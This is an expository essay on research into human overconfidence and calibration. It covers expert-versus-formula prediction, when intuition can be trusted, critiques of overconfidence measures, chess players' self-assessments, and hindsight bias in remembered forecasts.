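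Aiyer and colleagues found that experienced clinicians were better at recognising complicated cases and adjusting their confidence, and less likely to interpret neutral information as support for the diagnosis they already had in mind. But doctors often don't find out whether they were right. If a patient gets better, the diagnosis may have been correct, or the illness may have gone away by itself. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that clinicians who hear nothing act as if they had been right.

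Lichtenstein and colleagues described American weather forecasters as quite well calibrated, unlike the people in most other studies they reviewed. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that forecasters' probabilities were reliable for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and they have long thought about uncertainty. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every forecast to show how reliable it was.

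Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't tell why weather forecasters did so well on temperatures. The reason might be practice, special instructions, or that tomorrow's temperature is easier to predict than most things. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not. Overall, the company predicted too much rain, especially in summer, even though its forecasters had as much feedback as anyone. One possible reason is that viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need.

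### Experts against formulas

Researchers have also tested whether experts can predict better than a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a trainee would pass a course, with those of a simple statistical rule based on a few facts. The rule did about as well as the professionals or better in all but one study.

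In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people in 6% to 16%. In the rest there wasn't much difference.

These studies mostly measure accuracy. An expert who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is not overconfident, even if a formula would have been right 70% of the time. But overconfidence may be one reason experts do worse than formulas. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* quotes the explanation that experts "try to be too clever" by looking for complicated combinations of clues, and adds that this amounts to overconfidence. A formula also gives the same answer to the same case every time, which a tired person may not.

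Meehl described the best argument for overruling a formula. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Kuhn's objection to rules such as "90% of startups fail" is similar. But experts find such exceptions too readily. If most of the exceptions they found were real, they would beat the formulas more often.

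Formulas are less crude than the rules Kuhn dislikes, though, because they can include a startup's growth rate and market size if there is past data on them. The research supports using a few relevant details consistently, which is roughly what the consulting firm did when it scored startups after an interview.

Learning more about a case can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, a 2026 paper on how people diagnose common illnesses, discusses a 1965 experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students one man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

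More recently, economists compared professional forecasters with machine-learning programs that use public information and found that the professionals gave too much weight to their own judgement when predicting inflation and growth. This fits the finding about private information and suggests that many experts could do better by following the formula more closely.

Formulas need a long series of similar cases with known outcomes, and many outlier beliefs concern something that has happened rarely or never. In January 2020, for example, nobody had a good formula for predicting whether the disease in Wuhan would spread around the world. On questions like that, someone choosing between their own judgement and the experts' can't turn to a formula that has outperformed both.

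### When intuition is reliable

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out when people should trust an expert's instincts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, the psychologists who wrote it, had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied experienced firefighters who seemed to know what to do without comparing their options.

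They agreed that intuition is a form of recognition. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse has noticed something he has seen before, even if he can't say what it was. This can work only if the situation contains regular patterns, so that the same signs usually mean the same thing, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

Chess and neonatal nursing meet both conditions. Nurses on wards for premature babies can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test detects it. Long-range political forecasting and stock picking lack regular patterns, the first condition, so practice doesn't help much. Patterns can be regular without making the outcome certain, so poker players can become very skilled although luck decides many hands.

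The two conditions explain much of the difference between fields. Weather forecasters have both regular patterns and daily feedback. Doctors see real patterns, but their feedback is often late, ambiguous or missing. Finance directors find out within a year whether their range contained the return, but they can learn little from the stock market except how unpredictable it is. Mandel and Barnes also describe expert bridge players, who play many similar hands and soon see the result, as very well calibrated.

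Even so, the finance directors could have learned how unpredictable the market is, and they didn't. Feedback may also backfire. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes research in which experts tended to become more overconfident after hearing that they had been wrong, apparently because this threatened their self-image as experts. The effect was smaller when they first wrote a short paragraph about their values. Feedback seems to work worst when it feels like an accusation and best when it is routine, as it is for weather forecasters.

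Kahneman and Klein also agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound. People feel sure when they have a coherent story, and they can have one about a subject in which nobody can predict anything. An outsider would therefore do better to ask how regular the patterns in the subject are and how often the expert finds out whether a judgment was right. Amateurs can ask the same questions about themselves, but the answers will often be less favorable than they are for experts, since most people don't get quick feedback on unconventional theories.

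An expert's skill can also drop sharply outside familiar tasks. A doctor may be excellent at recognising a disease but poor at predicting how long the patient will live, and may feel equally sure about both.

### Experts compared with other people

Lewis asks how critics of experts are any better, and most direct comparisons favour the experts. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, statistics in psychology, and investment. Experts were generally less overconfident and had a better sense of what they did and didn't know, though they still misjudged their own knowledge in important ways.

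OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of a research journal on decision-making, summarises 17 studies of people who claimed to know things that they didn't. Real knowledge of a subject made people modestly less likely to do this, but feeling like an expert made them more likely to.

The most dangerous stage of learning may come early. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Dunning and Carmen Sanchez describe a "beginner's bubble". Complete beginners aren't especially overconfident, but people become strikingly so after a little learning and stay that way until their skill catches up. In a study of chess players, the stronger ones estimated their own skill more accurately. Someone who has read a few books on a subject and decided that the experts are wrong could well be in this bubble.

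Friedman's results are an exception, because his officials were about as overconfident as the people on Mechanical Turk. But his questions covered so many subjects that few of the officials, though experts by job title, can have been experts on most of them. The comparison therefore shows that a career in security doesn't by itself make someone cautious about facts they half remember.

The review *Are experts overconfident?* found overprecision in experts of every type and suggests that this is because nearly everyone is overprecise. Economic studies also found experts overconfident, sometimes inferring this from unwise decisions and inaccurate predictions.

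The review found the opposite pattern for overplacement, with experts tending to rate themselves too low compared with other people. This finding rests on a limited number of studies, most of which defined experts by their knowledge. Experts may assume that others know what they know. So an expert can be too sure of an answer and still underestimate how much more she knows than the person arguing with her. An amateur who takes her modesty at face value will also underestimate the difference.

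## Whether the measured overconfidence is real

In the early 1990s, several psychologists began to argue that comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can make sensible people look overconfident. If they are right, the measured overconfidence may be partly a product of the quizzes used to measure it, and someone with an unconventional belief has less reason to back down.

### Questions that trick people

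Rome is farther north than New York, but many people would say the opposite, because New York has colder winters and colder cities are usually farther north. Someone who applied that rule to randomly chosen pairs of cities would usually be right. But people who write quizzes like surprising answers, so their quizzes contain too many cases in which good rules fail. Quiz-takers then get fewer answers right than they expect, even though their confidence is about right for how often such rules work in ordinary life.

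The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin developed versions of this argument. Their solution is to define a set of things, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 people, and draw the questions from it at random. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) compared 35 sets of two-answer questions drawn this way with 95 sets chosen by other methods or by methods the researchers didn't describe.

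| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in other ways | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Drawn at random | 73% | 72% | 1 |

People were equally confident on both types of quiz, and only their accuracy differed. That is hard to explain if people simply have an inflated idea of what they know.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had already replied that random questions were just easier. In Gigerenzer's study, people got 72% of the random city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge ones. When Griffin and Tversky drew random questions on more obscure subjects, such as which of two American states had the higher voting rate, people got about half of them right and were overconfident again.

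### The hard-easy effect

Griffin and Tversky relied on the hard-easy effect. On two-answer quizzes, people tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% of the questions right, and underconfident above that. The usual explanation is that people don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. Juslin and colleagues think most of the effect is a statistical artifact.

The shape of the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100%, can produce apparent overconfidence. If a quiz is so hard that people are right only half the time, nobody can look underconfident, because 50% is the lowest possible answer. If it is so easy that everyone gets everything right, nobody can look overconfident. Careless use of the scale will therefore look like overconfidence on hard quizzes and underconfidence on easy ones.

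The other reason is luck. Suppose everyone is 75% confident and knows enough to get 75% right on average, but some people happen to score 80% and others 70%. A researcher who sorts them by score will conclude that the low scorers are overconfident by 5 points and the high scorers underconfident by 5, although all of them are perfectly calibrated. To avoid this, Juslin and colleagues used half of each set of questions to measure its difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

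They applied both corrections to 17 random sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by about 6 points for every 10-point drop in the share of correct answers. Afterwards it rose by 2 points for the same drop, which could have been chance. They warn that each correction depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

They also compared quizzes of randomly chosen questions with other quizzes that were equally hard, with 65% of answers correct on both. Overconfidence was 5 points on the random quizzes and 10 on the others, so the choice of questions matters even when difficulty is the same.

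Random selection doesn't always eliminate measured overconfidence, though. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Kevin Dorst (2023) showed 200 Americans random pairs of the country's 20 largest cities and asked which city in each pair had more people. On average, they were 80% confident and right 68% of the time. Given the trend in the earlier random sets, the expected gap was 2 or 3 points, not 12. This was one quiz on one subject, but it suggests that the review's average gap of 1 point doesn't hold generally.

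The argument about tricky questions also gives people little reason to trust their outlier beliefs, because they don't form those beliefs about topics drawn at random. An outlier belief often starts with plausible reasoning that leads to a conclusion most informed people don't reach. Sometimes the informed people have missed something, but often the question is like the one about Rome, where a rule that usually works fails.

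### Random error

People don't express their confidence precisely. Someone might say 80% today and 70% tomorrow about the same claim, and this inconsistency can look like bias.

Suppose a forecaster studies 200 days. On 100 of them the real chance of rain is 90%, and on the other 100 it is 10%. She always judges the chance correctly, but one time in ten she is distracted and writes down the wrong one of the two figures. A researcher can sort her forecasts by what she wrote or by the real chance of rain:

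| How the researcher sorts the days | Her average forecast | How often it rained | She looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days when she wrote 90% | 90% | 82% | Overconfident |
| Days when she wrote 10% | 10% | 18% | Overconfident |
| Days when the real chance was 90% | 82% | 90% | Underconfident |
| Days when the real chance was 10% | 18% | 10% | Underconfident |

All four rows describe the same forecaster. Smaller errors have a similar effect because someone who means 90% can overshoot by only 10 points but undershoot by much more. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used this kind of argument to reconcile two groups of studies. Studies that sorted answers by the real probability had generally found people too timid, while calibration studies, which sorted by the stated probability, had often found them too sure.

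Someone who relies on a forecaster sees only what she wrote. If the events she rates at 90% happen 82% of the time, that person should plan for 82%, whatever the cause of the gap. The cause does affect the remedy. She would do better to check her figures than to become more cautious in general, and a person whose confidence varies from day to day could estimate the same thing several times and average the results.

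Random error also seems too small to explain everything. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of random error to almost 40,000 answers, and it closely matched the calibration curve. On a quiz where people are right half the time, the model produces about 6 points of overconfidence, while the trend in the real data was 12 points for random questions and 20 for the others. Random error still probably accounts for some of the cases in which Friedman's security officials claimed certainty and were wrong.

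Inaccurate guessing may also explain why people in Moore and Healy's research overestimated their own scores on hard quizzes but thought others had done better than they had. Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 people whose guesses about their own scores were loosely related to the truth, and whose guesses about other people's scores were even more loosely related. The average score was 50, and people who scored 20 would on average guess about 34 for themselves and 44 for others.

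Random error should make people especially wary of their most unusual opinions, because the beliefs furthest from what experts think are also the most likely to contain a large error.

### Drivers who rightly think they are good

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people could rate themselves above average even if everyone were perfectly reasonable. Researchers have often taken such ratings as proof of overplacement.

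In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, 50 are good and never crash, and 50 are poor and have a 50% chance of crashing in their first year. None of them knows which kind they are. After a year, 25 of the poor drivers have crashed. Of the 75 who have not, 50 are good, so each of the 75 should think they have a two-thirds chance of being good. Three-quarters of the drivers now believe, without any error in reasoning, that they are probably in the better half.

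Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give a test for when such beliefs go too far. The share of people who make a claim about themselves, multiplied by how sure they are of it, can't exceed the share for whom the claim can be true. For the 100 drivers, 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which is exactly the share who can be in the better half. The survey in which 93% of American drivers called themselves better than average also passes if each was only slightly more than 50% sure, because the result is then about 0.47.

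Some surveys fail the test. In 1981, Ola Svenson reported that 82.5% of the American drivers he surveyed put themselves in the top 30% for skill. If they meant that they were more likely than not to be there, their beliefs would be accurate only if at least 41% of them were in the top 30%, well above the expected 30%. But drivers who weren't sure how good they were may have ranked themselves by their most likely level of skill or by the average of all the possible levels, and the two can give different answers.

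To remove the ambiguity, Benoît and colleagues had 129 people choose between two bets before an easy quiz of logic and maths puzzles. One paid $10 if they scored in the top 30%, and the other paid $10 if they drew a blue chip from a bag that was half blue and half red. Anyone who chose the quiz presumably thought they had at least a 50% chance of reaching the top 30%. If more than 60% of people had chosen it, some would have had to be wrong.

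They also compared bets with results. If 80 people in 100 bet as though they had at least a 60% chance of finishing in the top half, at least about 48 of them should finish there. Across two experiments, people did overplace themselves, although some of the tests did not show this. A 2009 draft that reported only one experiment found no overplacement. They also list four other studies with sound tests, two of which found overplacement and two of which didn't.

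The popular evidence for overplacement is weak, and the evidence from careful studies is mixed. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) distinguishes "true" overconfidence from "apparent" overconfidence, in which people's high opinion of themselves is justified by what they know. The distinction matters in practice because apparent overconfidence shouldn't lead to worse decisions.

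Someone whose outlier beliefs have never clearly failed is a little like a driver who hasn't crashed. They may reasonably think their judgement is probably good, but a third of the drivers without a crash were poor ones. If they have rarely tested their beliefs, their record is weaker evidence, like that of a driver who has hardly driven.

### Dorst's defence

Dorst, a philosopher, makes a broader objection. When psychologists find that people are right less often than they expected, they conclude that those people were more confident than their evidence justified. But a reasonable person can have bad evidence. He describes Georgie, a rational person who is wrong about a lot of geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook.

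Dorst thinks poor calibration is often good evidence of irrational overconfidence, as long as the researcher knows nothing relevant that the test-taker didn't. But researchers also learn how many questions people got right. When people do badly on a quiz, researchers should expect even a perfectly reasonable person to look overconfident on it, because part of the result was bad luck that nobody could have foreseen.

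To show this, he simulated someone who guesses how coins will land and knows exactly how biased each coin is. Over all the trials, she is perfectly calibrated. But when 60% of her guesses come true, her average confidence is about 73%, and when 90% come true, it is 77%. So the hard-easy effect appears even though she never misjudges a coin.

Dorst then divided his city questions into easy ones, which most people got right, and hard ones, which many got wrong. People were 75% confident on the hard questions and right 45% of the time. On the easy ones they were 85% confident and right 92% of the time. These gaps were larger than a perfect judge would produce. Adding random error to the simulation produced similar curves, but the errors had to be very large, typically around 30 points. Even then, only 183 of 8 million simulated quizzes had scores as low as 51.5%, and people scored lower than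 that on the real hard questions.

A different simulation, in which some people happen to have more misleading evidence than others, fitted the results well. Dorst says he thought of applying it only after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new questions.

Even if Dorst is right, Georgie still gets her geography wrong, and so does anyone who relies on her. He agrees that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were and how they could do better. That is what a person needs to know when deciding how much to trust an outlier belief. Once Georgie learns that her textbook is old, it would be unreasonable for her to stay as confident as before.

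### Chess players who know their ratings

Tournament chess is a good place to test the critics' argument, because players know how good they are from a public rating, usually called an Elo rating, that rises and falls with their results. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a 200-point advantage, this is about 0.76.

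Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players gave their official rating and the rating they thought would reflect their true ability, which was 89 points higher on average. Under the rating formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent is expected to score about 6.3 out of 10 against them, compared with 5 for an even match.

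The players were also overconfident when they predicted results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that average players expected to win six games out of ten against an opponent with the same rating, and that weaker players expected to win even more.

Tricky questions can't explain this overconfidence, because the players were answering a plain question about themselves. Random error alone would make about as many players underestimate themselves as overestimate themselves. According to Young (2025), 29% thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high, which leaves about 57% who thought it was too low. The driver example doesn't fit easily either, since it depends on people having little information about their own skill, and these players had ratings.

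Another possible explanation is that ratings lag behind players who are improving. A child who has learned a lot over the summer may be better than her rating, which changes only when she plays. But few people are still improving quickly after 19 years. And a year later, only 11.3% of the players who had claimed to be better than their rating had reached the rating they claimed.

That figure makes the players look a little worse than they were, because someone who claimed an extra 100 points and gained 60 counts as a failure. Ratings are also relative, so a player who improves only as fast as everyone else gains no points. Some players may have noticed their own progress and missed their rivals', but they would still have been wrong about how they compared with other players.

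The weakest players overestimated themselves the most, and the top players were well calibrated. Part of this pattern could be statistical, because players near the bottom have more room to err upwards and some of them have low ratings because of a recent run of bad luck. But by the same logic the top players should underrate themselves, and on average they didn't. Random error plus a general tendency for players to overrate themselves would fit the results better. David Dunning, who helped discover that unskilled people often overrate themselves, told the Association for Psychological Science that people who lack expertise don't know enough to notice.

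The volunteers in Heck and colleagues' study had no money at stake. In an earlier study, *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) offered players at a Portuguese chess tournament up to €10 for accurately predicting where they would finish. The organisers had posted everyone's ratings at the door. The players still overestimated their finishing position by 6 to 7 percentiles on average, and would have forecast better if they had made more use of what they knew about their opponents. Stronger players again made better forecasts. Poker players, who knew less about the competition, overestimated by 7 to 10 percentiles and forecast no better than chance.

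### What survives for each kind of overconfidence

The chess results are good evidence of overestimation, at least among average and weak players. Ratings compare players with one another, so the results are also evidence of overplacement, and much better evidence than surveys of drivers. But the study doesn't show how sure the players were of the higher ratings they claimed, so it provides little evidence about overprecision, which matters most for outlier beliefs. Juslin and colleagues suggest that people may judge themselves differently from how they judge facts, and that nobody had tested this.

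The critics have a strong case on factual questions with two possible answers. Much of the overconfidence in older studies probably came from the choice of questions, the limits of the confidence scale and random error, so it would be a mistake to assume that a typical person who is 75% confident is right only 65% of the time.

The case is weaker for ranges, which produce more overconfidence than two-answer questions do. Juslin and colleagues think random error explains most of the difference, but they also found a modest bias that affects only ranges, which they attribute to people staying too close to their first guess. Dorst points out that a 90% range combines two claims, that the truth is above the bottom figure and below the top one, and that each should be 95% likely. If only 75% of such claims are true on a hard quiz, ranges will miss at least 44% of the time, even for reasonable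 people.

That might excuse someone guessing the length of the Amazon without knowing the quiz is hard, but it is a poor excuse for the American finance directors, who could have checked their ranges against past stock market returns.

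## How knowing the outcome changes the memory of a prediction

Most people have only their memories of what they once believed, and by the time they check them, they usually know what happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects people's memories and judgements. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on the subject.

### Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow

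In early 1972, US President Richard Nixon was about to visit China and, three months later, the Soviet Union. In a study reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli university students to estimate the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

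Some time after the trip, the researchers returned unannounced and asked just under 120 of these students to fill in the same questionnaire again, giving the same probabilities as before. Students who had forgotten a probability were asked to give the one they would have given at the time. All the students then said which of the events they believed had happened.

For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The proportion was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were several months apart. Memory was less distorted for events that hadn't happened. Only 57% of students generally remembered giving lower probabilities to these events than they really had, which could have been chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may hardly notice when something doesn't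 happen.

The researchers also fitted lines to the students' typical answers, which give these figures:

| Probability first given | Recalled, if the event happened | Recalled, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 60% | 76% | 45% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

The table probably exaggerates the bias. The events that happened were mostly ones the students had thought likely, so a student who had carelessly given one of them a 20% chance would probably have given a higher figure if asked again, even without knowing the outcome. But careless answers would be too high about as often as too low, so they don't explain why three-quarters of the students erred in the same direction.

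The students' faulty memories made the past look less surprising. Of the events they had originally called impossible, 10% happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Very few of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. If someone gives an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% after it happens, they will think their Brier score was 0.25 instead of 0.49, and may see no need to improve.

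### Experiments with invented outcomes

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by Fischhoff that a medical journal reprinted in 2003, describes experiments in which he controlled what people believed had happened, as he and Beyth could not in their Nixon study. He had students read a short passage about an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some weren't told the ending. Others read one of four endings, presented as true. Everyone then judged how likely each ending had been, based on the passage.

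| Ending | Probability given by students who didn't know the ending | Probability given by students told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students judged an ending more likely after reading that it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also affected which facts they thought mattered. For example, students who believed the British had won thought it was important that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought this mattered much less.

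Another group of 80 students also read an ending, but Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know it. When 94 others guessed what uninformed students had answered, knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. So people overestimated both what they would have known and what others had known, which is one reason they often judge people harshly for decisions that turn out badly.

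### How large the effect is

Researchers often express the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A *d* of 0 means knowing the outcome makes no difference.

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar result.

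Replications of the version of Fischhoff's experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues, who published their plan in advance, found no clear difference between Brazilians who knew the outcome and those who didn't, and only a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons.

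| Source | Evidence | Size of effect (*d*) | Share of uninformed people who give a lower figure than the average informed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | About 0.35 | 63% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | 890 people | 0.60 | 73% |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people | 0.12 | 55% |

The last column assumes that answers follow a bell curve, so 50% would mean no effect. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the open-science organisation FORRT's list of replications, includes a second failure, from 2024. Its description closely resembles that of the Brazilian study, so the two may report the same data.

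Hindsight bias is probably real but modest on average. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for "almanac" questions, such as the length of a river, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events. But laboratory studies usually ask people about their judgements soon afterwards, and Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows with time. It may therefore be larger for unconventional beliefs, which people often look back on after years.

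The replications also don't test memory directly, because they ask people what they would have thought rather than what they did think. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested both kinds of judgment in a single experiment and found hindsight bias in each.

### Three parts of hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs separate hindsight bias into memory distortion, belief in inevitability, and belief in foreseeability. Suppose a voter thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the voter might misremember their estimate as 80% (memory distortion), think that Obama was bound to win given the state of the economy (inevitability), or think that they personally could have seen it coming (foreseeability).

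Hindsight bias can distort people's memory of a forecast without making the outcome seem more inevitable or foreseeable. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* compared people's answers before and after they learned the outcome. Their recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the outcome, but they rated it 8.5 points less inevitable and 12.6 points less foreseeable than before. So a person can sincerely say that nobody could have predicted something while remembering their own forecast as better than it was.

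Whether people say a failure was foreseeable seems to depend partly on whether they might be to blame for it. According to Roese and Vohs, people tend to say they couldn't have seen a failure coming when they had some control over it, as with a setback at work. Bystanders are more likely to say they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

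Memory distortion does the most direct damage to someone trying to work out how far to trust their outlier beliefs, because it changes their record of past predictions. The other two parts affect what they learn from that record. For example, someone who thinks a crash was inevitable will give too much credit to whoever predicted it, including themselves.

### Why memories move towards the outcome

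One explanation is anchoring. A person asked to recall an old forecast might start from how likely the event seems now and lower that figure too little. Another explanation is that people have forgotten the original figure and rebuild it from what they know today. Learning the outcome strengthens their memory of the facts that fit it, so the rebuilt figure is too high. Knowing the outcome may also make the original figure harder to recall.

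Studies that model memory statistically suggest that rebuilding the memory contributes more to hindsight bias than failing to retrieve the original. Experiments can also separate rebuilding from anchoring. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) found that people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they learned only the true values of other, related things. For example, someone might guess Kenya's population and then learn the populations of several neighbouring countries. They haven't seen a correct answer to anchor on, but they misremember their guess in line with what they have learned about the region. In a related experiment, people saw the correct numbers in a form that taught them nothing about the countries, and their memories didn't shift towards the truth.

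These results suggest that hindsight bias is partly a side effect of learning, which improves people's later estimates but makes their earlier ones hard to remember. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, the distorted memories appeared along with better estimates for new items.

People can partly set aside a known outcome and recover their earlier point of view. Salmen and colleagues had people judge an event in hindsight, then judge it again as if they didn't know the outcome. The second estimates were lower.

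People can also misremember when they became confident. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which participants watched events unfold and repeatedly estimated how they would end. Afterwards, participants correctly remembered how their confidence had risen, but thought each rise had come earlier than it did. Someone who became convinced of a market crash in the week it began may therefore remember being convinced a month earlier.

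### How experts remember and defend their forecasts

Philip Tetlock's research suggests that political experts can misremember their forecasts, even though they make them carefully and about subjects they know well. Many were overconfident, and according to a summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, many said they had given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. Tetlock notes that it is hard to persuade people they were wrong if they think they were right. Foxes, who draw on several theories, misremembered their forecasts less than hedgehogs, who rely on one.

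Even experts who accepted that an event had surprised them changed their minds too little. Tetlock used the odds they had given beforehand to calculate how much they should have changed their minds. Foxes changed theirs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. If the evidence should have lowered an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, the typical fox would have ended up at about 62% and the typical hedgehog at about 74%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the theory that had failed.

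Tetlock catalogued the reasons that experts gave for keeping their theories in a 1999 paper, *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. There were seven, given here with illustrations:

- The conditions for the forecast were never met. ("I said the reforms would work if the government carried them out, and it didn't.")
- Something from outside the theory interfered, such as a sudden death or an economic shock.
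- The forecast was almost right. Someone who expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.
- The forecast was wrong only on timing, and the event will still happen.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to learn much from a single forecast.
- It was the right mistake to make. Overestimating the Soviet Union, for instance, was safer than underestimating it.
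- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true, but people who use them seldom apply them to their successes. Someone who correctly predicted a vote decided by one percentage point was almost wrong, and should say so. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed favoured these defences more than experts whose forecasts had succeeded.

People with outlier beliefs can use the same excuses, especially the one about timing. Someone who has predicted a fall in house prices every year for a decade can say each time that it is only late. Attaching a date to the forecast rules out this excuse. The excuse that a forecast was almost right is harder to guard against. The only way is to decide in advance what will count as a near miss, and to count forecasts that were almost wrong as well as those that were almost right.

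The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cites the Nixon study and says that it matches the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely seem, or let themselves seem, very surprised by events they are following.

It is unclear whether expertise generally reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that people familiar with a task showed less of it. Guilbault and colleagues found no such relationship, and Roese and Vohs say their study used a larger sample and a stricter definition of expertise.

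Two baseball studies point in opposite directions on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. In one, expert and novice players swung real bats at a simulated ball, predicted where it would go, saw the result and then tried to recall their prediction. The experts' memories were more accurate. In the other, reported in *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (2016), people read an essay about baseball and then tried to answer questions as if they hadn't. The more they knew about the game, the worse they were at this. In another experiment in the same paper, people thought they would have known more of the answers without help on subjects where they considered themselves experts.

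The two studies may not conflict, because the batters recalled something they had said moments before, while the readers judged what they would have known. Roese and Vohs had suggested that expertise might reduce memory distortion but increase people's belief that they could have foreseen an outcome. If so, a specialist might remember an old forecast fairly well when asked directly, but greatly overrate how much she would have known about something she never forecast.

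### People who forget that they changed their minds

People can misremember their past opinions even when no event has proved anyone right. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams tested this in *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018) by first asking people whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, the participants read an article arguing for only one side, gave their current opinion, and tried to recall their earlier one.

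People who read an article against their own view were more likely to change their minds. But they remembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one, so many didn't realise how much they had changed. This bias had little to do with how well they understood the article.

In *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (2023), Philipp Sprengholz and colleagues compared people's memories with what had been recorded during the pandemic, across four studies with 10,776 people in 11 countries. People's memories of how risky the virus had seemed, how much they had trusted institutions and how carefully they had protected themselves depended heavily on their current views. Memories were more distorted among people who identified strongly with being vaccinated or unvaccinated, and the two groups' memories were distorted in opposite directions.

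Telling people about common memory errors didn't help, and neither did small payments for accuracy. Large payments helped somewhat, which suggests that people can recover part of what they used to think if they have a good enough reason to try.

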